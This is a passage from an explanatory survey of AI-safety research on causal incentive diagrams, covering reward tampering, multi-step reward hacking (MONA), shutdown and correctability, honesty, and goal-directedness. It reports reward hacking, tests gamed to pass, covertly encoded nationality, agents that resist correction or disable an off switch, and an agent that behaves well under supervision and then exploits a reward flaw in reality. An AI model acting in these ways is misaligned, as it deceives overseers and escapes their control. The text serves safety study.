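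Farquhar and colleagues consider it most principled to set the default by simulating how the delicate variable would develop under a policy that the designers trust. This requires a good model of the whole system. Designers who only know how the variable usually changes can use that pattern instead. If they expect little change, they can hold the variable at its present value, as the frozen preference model does. The assumed value must never depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, because that would restore the path.

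To train on such an objective, the designers need a causal graph that separates the delicate variables from the rest. They also have to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard for something like a belief. And they need to know what reward an action would earn in a state that a different action would have produced. Experiments alone can't determine this, except for effects within one time step. The designers can calculate it in a simulation, where they know the functions, but elsewhere they have to rely on approximations or further assumptions. They also have to make an ethical judgment about which variables count as delicate, because the method doesn't specify them.

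In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent's task is to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short one would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. The researchers then treated the person's position as delicate and held it at its current value when scoring each action. Pushing now gains nothing, because the agent scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one.

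The agent still responds to the person's position. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the water by accident. It then took the short path, which was now clear, and its average reward rose to 1.43. This flexibility is useful, but the objective would give the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

The main objection to path-specific objectives is that an agent that is indifferent to a variable may still damage it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the variable should be "stable", meaning that an agent is unlikely to do harm by influencing it unintentionally. They compare this with software that makes users type a command in full before deleting their files, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion. Path-specific objectives similarly suit variables that are robust to accidental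 harm, even if they are vulnerable to deliberate interference.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained simulated recommenders on ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who received good recommendations came back more often. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but left the recommenders free to build loyalty. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which strengthens their interest in those topics whether or not the recommender gains from it.

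Farquhar and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that a system is unstable, while stability is hard to prove. They suggest a case in which the content that most interests a person now would also radicalise them. The variation on the recommender in the section on influence is such a case. In it, calm users click on 90% of inflammatory posts and polarised users on 60%. A program scored on the initial opinion gets 0.81 by showing inflammatory posts to everyone, and 72% of users end up polarised. The original objective included the clicks lost when people became polarised, but the redesigned one leaves them out.

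### Penalties for impact

An impact measure penalises an agent for changing its environment, whether or not it had a reason to. Farquhar and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures, including those that Alexander Turner and Victoria Krakovna published with their colleagues in 2020. An agent with a path-specific objective tries neither to change the delicate variable nor to keep it constant.

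The recommender can illustrate the difference. Suppose the company goes back to rewarding real clicks but subtracts a penalty for each user whose opinion differs from what it would have been after a neutral post. The best policy depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty per changed opinion, in clicks | Best policy | Real clicks | Users who end up polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.26 | Inflammatory posts for everyone | 0.676 | 72% |
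| From 0.26 to 2.13 | Match the post to the estimate | 0.589 | 38.4% |
| More than 2.13 | Neutral posts for everyone | 0.410 | 30% |

With a penalty in the middle range, the program behaves exactly like the redesigned one. A larger penalty also removes the side effect, which the path-specific objective couldn't do, but it reduces the remaining clicks by almost a third. To choose the penalty, the company has to decide how many clicks it would give up to prevent a changed opinion, which is the kind of judgement that path-specific objectives are meant to avoid.

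The penalty also leaves intact the path from the post through the later opinion to utility, so the program still has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. It now gains by keeping them where a neutral post would leave them. If the company instead penalized change from the opinion a user held last year, the program would gain by stopping people from changing their minds for their own reasons.

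### Reward tampering

Some agents may be able to influence the process that calculates their reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function the same but feeds it misleading information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination.

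The diagram for reward function tampering has two routes to the next reward:

Action → Next state → Next reward

Action → Next reward function → Next reward

The designers want the agent to use the route through the state. In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function's settings by stepping on certain squares. An optimal ordinary agent uses these squares to make both rocks and diamonds earn a reward, then collects both.

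Everitt and colleagues analyse four remedies, all of which cut the arrow from the next reward function to the next reward. They differ in what determines the reward instead and in how the agent plans:

| Remedy | What determines the reward instead | What the agent does on the grid | What it may still have an incentive to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current function, allowing for later changes | The reward function at the time of planning | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Preserve its reward function |
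| Current function, ignoring later changes | The reward function at the time of planning | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds | Nothing that involves the reward function |
| Direct learning | The user's actual preferences, which the agent has to infer | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds | Get more information from the user |
| Counterfactual reward function | The function that would exist if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds | Learn what that function would have been |

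The agents that use their current reward function behave differently because of another path. The next reward function determines what the agent will do next:

Action → Next reward function → Next action → Later state → Reward

An agent that expects that its reward function may change protects its present goal from correction, because otherwise its later self would pursue a different goal. Designers can remove this incentive by making the agent plan as if its present self would choose all later actions, which cuts the arrow in the diagram from the next reward function to the next action. The agent then has no reason to resist or seek correction.

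These conclusions also require other arrows to be absent from the diagram. The reward function may affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed at the time. For agents that take later changes to the reward function into account, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not fully meet these assumptions, but say that knowing them lets designers judge each case.

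CIRL uses direct learning. An incentive to learn more about the user is usually welcome, but an agent could act on it by interrogating people against their will. The designers must also specify how the user's behaviour reflects their preferences, because the agent never sees the true reward and can't check. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction that it should have accepted. The counterfactual method doesn't need that specification, but with it the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

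For input tampering, the diagram needs a node for the relationship between the world and what the reward function observes, labelled "Sensors" here:

Action → State → Observation → Reward

Action → Sensors → Observation → Reward

In this version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. This replaces the arrow from Observation to Reward with a path through those beliefs. An agent that knows it has taped a picture to its camera need not believe that it has found a diamond, so it gets no reward for the picture. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent must also plan as if the model that produces its beliefs will stay the same, just as it must for the reward function. Otherwise, it may have an incentive to preserve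 that model.

Another remedy removes no arrows from the diagram but bases the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the reward function can withhold reward from an agent that has tampered. Such a function exists for any task that some fixed, non-random policy can reliably perform, since it could reward only an agent that follows that policy. But anyone who knew the policy could program it directly, so the practical problem is to find a more general function that still detects tampering.

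None of these remedies helps if the reward function pays for the wrong thing in the first place.

### Cutting the route through later rewards

An agent can also exploit a flawed reward over several steps without tampering with the reward function. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. At least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward, so none is sufficient by itself. People may find it hard to detect because an early step can look harmless or make later evaluations less reliable.

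Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error on rewards, encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

Action → Reward now

Action → Later states → Later rewards

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action on its immediate reward alone, so later rewards no longer count towards that action's utility. An agent trained only in this way might never learn to prepare for anything, so an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action seems likely to be later:

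reward for the action = immediate reward + approval

The overseer can be a person, a trained model or even a research project, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. If it did, a path would again run from the action through its later consequences to the agent's utility. Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test to prove that the MONA agent has control incentives only on the state, reward and approval at the current step. An ordinary agent also has them on all later states and rewards.

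The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments. The language model in two of them was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task there had two steps:

| Environment | Agent | Task | What ordinary training produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Language model | Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Correct tests that are too easy to pass |
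| Loan applications | Language model | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | Rewritten applications that secretly encode nationality |
| Camera dropbox | Simple grid agent | Move one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera, then scoring twice |

In the programming environment, the training reward checked whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost trivial code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote code that did much better on those tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

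MONA prevented the multi-step hack in all three environments without any extra information about which behaviour was bad, and it could work well even with noisy approval. But when the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return, as the restored path would suggest, even though the training was still short-sighted.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step, such as a chatbot flattering people for an immediate reward. The agent also has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving its current action. Removing the incentive from training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may have picked up goals from another source.

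MONA may also make agents less capable. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose dangers they thought were still limited. They meant it for later systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate.

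### Shutdown instructions

Designers want the agent to influence some variables in certain ways, and for those variables cutting the path is wrong or insufficient. For example, a person who may need to switch a system off wants it not to interfere with their decision, but also wants it to tell them what they need to know and to keep the off switch working.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this situation with two decisions by the agent:

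Earlier actions → Request ⇢ Response → Shutdown → Person's utility

The earlier actions can affect whether the person asks the agent to stop, and the response can determine whether it does. The utility here is the person's, which the agent may or may not be maximising. Zero stands for an acceptable outcome. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If someone intervenes to make the person request shutdown, the agent shuts down with certainty.
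- **Vigilance.** The person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, their expected utility would be lower if the agent continued than if it stopped. They may also request it at other times.
- **Caution.** If the agent were always shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least zero.

The agent has to ensure vigilance by not deceiving the person and by giving them the information they need. Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever stopping is better, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always stopped, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always stopping is at least zero.

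Suppose a third of a chatbot's users would gain 1 point from continuing a conversation, the rest would lose 1 point, and stopping is worth 0. If all three conditions hold, and users ask to stop only when they would lose by continuing, they gain 1/3 of a point on average. If the chatbot ignores requests to stop, or talks people out of making them, users lose 1/3 of a point on average. They lose the same amount if the chatbot obeys but has arranged to delete a user's photographs when it closes, a loss of 2 points. Everyone then prefers to continue, so even a vigilant user need not ask to stop. The caution condition rules out making it harmful to stop the chatbot in this way.

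The guarantee covers the person's overall utility, so it doesn't rule out every form of manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the benefit of the cure outweighs the harm of the manipulation, the agent can satisfy all three conditions. The conditions also apply to a particular pairing of agent and person, so an agent that meets them with an attentive supervisor may fail them with a distracted one.

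A system can serve people well without leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot policy that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. They call it "shutdown aligned" because it still shuts down whenever it should, which it can do by working out what the user really wants. Such a policy needs no supervision, but people have to trust the agent's knowledge of their values.

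Carey and Everitt review three earlier approaches, none of which guarantees the behaviour they want:

- **Utility indifference** gives the agent a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction. But the agent has no reason to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down, to make sure the instruction is correct, or to avoid creating other agents that won't stop.
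- **Causal indifference** scores the agent as if someone had set the instruction from outside, which makes it a kind of path-specific objective. The agent then prepares for every instruction it might receive, so it looks after the equipment and avoids creating agents that won't stop. It still has no incentive to keep the person properly informed.
- **CIRL** gives the agent a reason to learn from instructions, and it obeys a person who always gives the best ones. It may ignore a person who makes mistakes, or an instruction that conflicts with false assumptions built into the agent. In the second case, the correction fails exactly when people need it.

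Under both indifference methods, the agent has no incentive to mislead the person about whether to shut it down, but it also has no incentive to inform them. As of 2023, Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that made systems accept correction across all plausible toy examples. They propose a new algorithm that builds in vigilance and caution directly. Designers can use it only if they can approximate vigilance and caution, which both involve judgements about what is good for the person.

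### Rewarding honest answers

To get honest answers from a system, its developers might want to add an arrow, from the truth to the reward. They can do this only for facts that they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, examines what happens with the others. Suppose a person labels computer code as correct or faulty, and training rewards a program for giving the same answer:

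Code's correctness → Program's evidence ⇢ Answer → Reward

Code's correctness → Evaluator's verdict → Reward

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the program considers most likely. If the program is capable enough and has enough information, the honest answer is also the true one. A reward for true answers would therefore favour honesty, but the program is actually rewarded for matching the evaluator. The paper uses the term "evaluation simulator" for a program that predicts the evaluator's verdict.

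If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the program can learn to predict, every program that is optimal for the training reward is a dishonest evaluation simulator. When the program's best guess differs from the verdict it expects from the evaluator, it scores higher by giving that verdict. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node, provided that the best answer depends on the state of the environment and that the answer affects the reward only directly. It doesn't cover cases like the stock price predictor, whose answers can change what happens.

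Another theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code with a well-hidden fault. A program that reports the truth and one that predicts the evaluator give the same answers in training and earn the same reward, but they give different answers on the faulty code. A training method that does not favor either of two equally capable programs may therefore produce the one that predicts the evaluator, even though all the feedback was correct.

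Both theorems concern questions about the value of a single variable. They assume that the program and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand each question in the same way, and that the program is right about whatever it observes directly. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and judges as well as their evidence allows, which the paper describes as too optimistic. Without these assumptions, honest answers would probably be harder to obtain, and if the program's concepts were very different from its developers', it might be unclear what an honest answer is.

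The condition that matters most to a designer is that the training method does not favour one capable program over another. According to the paper's summary, no method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest program. A method that could read a program's beliefs from its internal workings, and reward it for reporting them, would favour honest programs. The paper suggests research in that direction but offers no solution. A method based on behaviour might also happen to favour honest programs, for example because they are simpler to learn, but its developers would need evidence for that beyond the training rewards. The second theorem shows that such a method can fail, but not how likely it is to.

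## Checking whether the diagram predicts a real system

The tests in the earlier sections predict a real system's behaviour only if the system is an agent, optimises the utility in the diagram, does so well, and works in an environment that matches the arrows and keeps matching them. Researchers have found ways to check each of these assumptions, and cases where each one fails.

### Systems that would adapt

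*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, since the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

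Suppose one service uses the trained recommender from the earlier sections, which shows everyone inflammatory posts under the invented figures given there. A second service shows everyone the same posts because an editor wrote a rule requiring it. If such posts polarised only 30% of calm users instead of 60%, the first service's recommender, once retrained, would show neutral posts to users it estimates to be calm. The editor's rule would stay the same, so a diagram that treats the rule as a click-maximising decision would wrongly predict the same change at the second service.

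If the first service doesn't retrain its program, the program won't adapt either. By this definition, a frozen program is not an agent on its own. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat. If the heater began to cool the room, a thermostat already on the wall would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore count as an agent together, as do a trained program and its training. A diagram of such a program predicts what training would produce, so a change in the world after release affects that prediction only once somebody retrains the program.

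### Recovering the nodes from experiments

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure that works out which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose (X) only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it:

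D → X → U

An experimenter who doesn't know the node types can find them in four steps:

1. Give each variable a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that sets it. For X this is the chance of slipping, for U the chance that the cheese is on the right, and for D the mouse's decision rule.
2. Pick two nodes and hold all the others fixed. Change one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds. Do this for every pair, in both directions. After a change to a mechanism, let the mouse play enough rounds to learn about it.
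3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, cut the first variable off from its effects and check that the second mechanism still responds. Then undo this, cut the second variable off from its effects, and check that the response disappears. If the arrow passes both checks, mark it.
4. If a marked arrow leaves a variable's mechanism, label that variable a utility. If a marked arrow enters its mechanism, label it a decision. The rest are chance nodes.

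The table gives the mouse's chance of getting the cheese before and after two changes:

| | Mouse chooses right | Mouse chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original world | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Either change makes the mouse switch to the left, so the mechanisms of U and X both have arrows to the mouse's decision rule. The arrow from U's mechanism passes the first check because U has no effects to cut. It passes the second because the mouse would stop responding to where the cheese was if its choice no longer affected where it went. The arrow from X's mechanism fails the first check, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on its position. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance node, since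 the mouse's position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, every agent must respond optimally to every change and break ties the same way each time, and the experimenter must be able to give each node any function of its parents. They consider the assumption about how decisions connect to utilities the most restrictive. It fails in CIRL, where a person and a machine share a utility, and the procedure then treats the two as one agent. It also fails if an agent can affect its utility only through the way another agent responds to its policy. The procedure then labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes.

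The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter measures. If the recommender's diagram had no node for clicks, the procedure would label the user's later opinion a utility, because the recommender adapts to that opinion and no other variable downstream of it would explain why.

For a large AI system, the procedure would take many training runs. Kenton and colleagues suggest also using it in thought experiments, one of which answers an objection from outside the group. In 2019 Paul Christiano questioned whether incentive analysis was reliable, using the example of actor-critic training, which raises the same difficulty as Q-learning in the section on influence. A critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. It seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its utility. No path from the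 critic's decision to its utility then passes through the state of the environment or the reward, so the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on either, although the system as a whole is plainly trying to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues reply that this diagram is wrong. The actor would choose differently if the critic's predictions followed a different rule, so the actor is also an agent. The tests for a single agent don't apply to the corrected diagram, and in 2022 Kenton and colleagues had no concept of incentive for the joint behaviour of an actor and critic. They also offer a coarser diagram with one agent, whose action affects the state, which in turn affects the reward. That diagram admits instrumental control incentives on both the state and the reward. The reply shows how to correct the mistake, but it also confirms Christiano's point that a plausible diagram can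 give false reassurance. The graphical tests don't reveal the error because they assume the node types are correct.

### What the learning algorithm optimises

Even if the utility node matches the reward, the training algorithm may not maximise that reward in the environment where it runs. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when something changes an agent's action before it takes effect. This could be a supervisor who overrides dangerous actions, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. They compared four algorithms, which differ in how they estimate the later consequences of an action:

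- **Q-learning** assumes that the agent will take the best available action next.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes that the agent will take whatever action its current policy picks next.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually took place, after any modification.
- **Evolution strategies** make no estimates for single actions. They try whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

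If nothing modifies the agent's actions, all four aim at the same policy. To tell them apart, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. The environment randomly reverses this choice 10% of the time. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor stops the agent, which then gets −3.

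The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, and each arrived at the same policy every time. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules:

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to act | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
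| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Only evolution strategies did better, by behaving well in the simulation so that they could exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning never adapted to the supervisor, however often the supervisor stopped it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here because they leave the flaw in the reward where the supervisor can see it.

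A drafter who looked only at the environment would draw one diagram for all four algorithms. To predict their behaviour, Langlois and Everitt instead draw the causal structure that each algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure of the world. All their diagrams include a node for the modification rule and a decision node for the policy. With evolution strategies, the modification rule affects every action:

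Modification rule ⇢ Policy → Action → Reward

Modification rule → Action

For Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, the second line is missing. The modification rule then affects the reward only through the policy, so the graph rules out a response incentive on it. The diagram for Empirical Sarsa includes the modification of later actions but not of the current one, which explains why that agent avoided the supervised setting but did not try to look honest once there.

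Langlois and Everitt prove that a simple form of Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody modified its actions, even though its training data is full of modified actions. This holds if the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state.

Whether this is good depends on the modification. In a second environment, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the effects of both modifications, so they left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases only if they decide which interventions the algorithm treats as part of the environment. With Q-learning,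 they could record the move the agent chose after drinking, so that the algorithm treats the random moves as part of how the environment responds.

The experiments show that knowing the reward and the environment isn't enough to choose a diagram. They used only small grids and simple algorithms, so they don't tell us which diagram fits a large modern system.

### Measuring goal-directedness

If nobody can inspect the training algorithm, the system's behaviour may still show how well an objective explains it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this. It shares two authors with *Discovering Agents* and lists several faults in that paper's procedure. For example, the procedure finds an agent only if the causal model includes mechanism nodes, even though a model can describe the same system without them. It also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas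 MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure the degree of goal-directedness.

Their measure asks how much better someone could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. For each level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies range from careless to optimal pursuit of the utility. They then pick the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. For a policy π that makes one decision D with n options, the score is

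MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n)],

where π′ ranges over those policies. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of this behaviour has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any utility that the decision can't affect.

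The score can help to determine which of two objectives a system is pursuing. Here are the results for the original recommender and the redesigned one from the last section, calculated with the same invented figures:

| Policy | Score for real clicks | Score for clicks predicted from the initial opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory posts for everyone | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Match the post to the estimate | 0.05 | 0.69 |

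Each policy gets the maximum score for the objective it optimises and almost nothing for the other. But the editor's fixed rule would also score 0.69 for real clicks, because the measure depends only on what a system does in its current environment. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that measuring a system after interventions, as *Discovering Agents* does, might separate true goals from apparent ones.

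They tested the measure on a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without the wind pushing it off a cliff. Policies that chose the best move less often scored lower. They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to two, three and four, and trained an optimal policy for each version. The scores for the four versions, from narrowest goal to widest, were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. A system's success is weaker evidence that it is trying to reach the goal when many policies would also succeed.

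The score was also calculated without specifying a utility in advance, by searching for the utility that best explains the behaviour. This score stayed between 32 and 36 in all four versions, because the optimal policies kept heading for the nearest part of the goal and so looked as if they were pursuing a narrower target.

The choice of variables can distort such a search. Any policy that never randomises is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a language model's score for producing its own text would reveal little. If a system pursues something that nobody measured, its score can be misleadingly low. The method also requires researchers to run other policies in the same environment and may take too much computation for large systems.

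### How fully language models use their abilities

A system can have the right goal and still pursue it poorly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make full use of the abilities they have. Their measure compares a model's performance with two others, that of random choice and that of an agent which has the model's abilities and uses them fully:

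goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it made mistakes. Suppose random choice produces towers averaging 15 cm, a model's skill at measuring would allow it to build towers of 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16.5 cm. Its score is then 0.75.

The researchers gave models a virtual set of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

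- **Information gathering.** Build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%.
- **Cognitive effort.** Divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, with the heights given.
- **Plan and execute.** Find such a division and then build it, although 20% of actions turn into random ones and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
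- **Combined.** Do the same without being told the heights.

To measure a model's capabilities, the researchers tested each skill separately. For the first task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

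Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, most clearly when gathering information. They often took too few measurements to learn the blocks' heights, although most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information gathering and combined tasks, but the difference was too small to be certain. Prompts that urged the models to try hard helped only somewhat.

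A causal influence diagram may show that a model has an incentive to learn something, but the model may still not learn it. In the last section, direct learning relied on the agent's incentive to find out what its user wants. A designer who depends on such an incentive has to check that the system acts on it. It is also a mistake to take a model's inaction as proof that it lacks a harmful incentive, because a later model with the same training objective might pursue that objective more fully.

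All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers also left out "thinking" models, which often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Two later papers suggest what to look for in newer systems. One of them, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), examines how readily language models abandon a familiar action when it stops working. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards the optimal policy, making them switch more often where switching was optimal and less often elsewhere, but only if they already tried the right action sometimes. When the researchers made switching rare in the training text, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. A diagram can therefore describe the reward correctly and still predict a policy that the model never learns.

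*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable. A system with other goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it, for instance to avoid being modified. Its behaviour could then fit a different utility node as well as it fits the one the drafter chose.

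### When one mechanism depends on another

A diagram can mislead even when every arrow is in the right place. Kenton and colleagues found such a case in the redesigned recommender, which earns a reward for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Its diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on the later opinion O, but it doesn't show how the company built the user model. In the last section, that model predicted how often people would click if their opinions didn't change. A more common method is to train the model on past users' clicks. Many of those users had already changed their minds by the time they clicked, so the model also learns the effects of that change.

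With the invented figures, inflammatory posts polarise 60% of users who start out calm, so these users click on 58% of inflammatory posts, compared with 50% of neutral ones. A model trained on these clicks predicts more clicks for inflammatory posts whether the user starts out calm or polarised, so the recommender shows everyone inflammatory posts. As in the original design, 72% of users end up polarised. If inflammatory posts polarised only 30% of calm users, the model would predict a 34% click rate on these posts from calm users, and the recommender would show neutral posts to users it estimated to be calm. The recommender's policy depends on how posts change opinions, even though its diagram has no path from the later opinion to utility.

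The missing connection is between mechanisms:

Rule for O → Rule for U → Policy

The rule for how users' opinions change affects the rule for predicting clicks, which affects the policy. Kenton and colleagues say this example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", including earlier work by several of the same researchers. They think the diagram in *Agent Incentives* was probably meant to represent a model built in some other way, but a reader can't tell that from the diagram. They conclude the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism apart from the agent's decision rule depends on another mechanism. If one does, whoever draws the diagram has to include the mechanism nodes. In 2022 they left open how to extend the tests to such cases.

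The condition often holds for physical processes. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country. The condition is less safe to assume for people and trained components, because they can adapt. If users learn that a service tends to show them inflammatory posts, they may trust it less, and the probabilities for O will then change with the policy. A chance node with a fixed rule can't represent this change, but drawing the users as agents or adding an arrow between the mechanisms would show it.

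### Whose causal model the diagram shows

A diagram of the environment predicts a system's behaviour only to the extent that the system has learned how its environment works. For example, a Q-learning agent with a supervisor acts as if the supervisor didn't exist, so a diagram that includes the supervisor doesn't predict the agent's behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt give conditions under which a system must have learned the correct causal structure.

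Richens and Everitt consider an agent that stays optimal when interventions, or random mixtures of them, change its environment. The agent knows which change has taken place and chooses its policy accordingly. They prove that, for almost all environments that meet their conditions, an observer who knows the agent's utility and sees only its policies can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect the utility.

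The gardener from the first section illustrates the idea of the proof. Running the sprinkler gives a utility of 5, and leaving it off gives 10 if a rain front comes and 0 otherwise, so the gardener should leave it off if the chance of a front is above one half. Suppose somebody can bring on a front at will and does so with probability q, leaving the weather alone otherwise. If a front comes naturally on a fraction x of days, its total chance is

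q + (1 − q) · x.

An observer raises q gradually and sees the gardener stop using the sprinkler when q passes 2/7. Setting the total chance to one half at that point gives x = 0.3, the true value. A gardener who switched at any other point would sometimes make the wrong choice. The proof recovers the rest of the model from similar switching points under many different interventions.

The theorem applies only if the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables the observer is trying to learn about, so it doesn't cover the later opinion in the recommender example. The best decision must also depend on the environment, because an agent with one action that is always best doesn't need to know anything about the environment. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model, which becomes less accurate as the agent's mistakes grow.

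In 2025 Richens and colleagues published a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. An agent that reliably achieves goals with several steps must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that model must be more accurate if the goals have more steps or the agent fails less often. The result assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, and it doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

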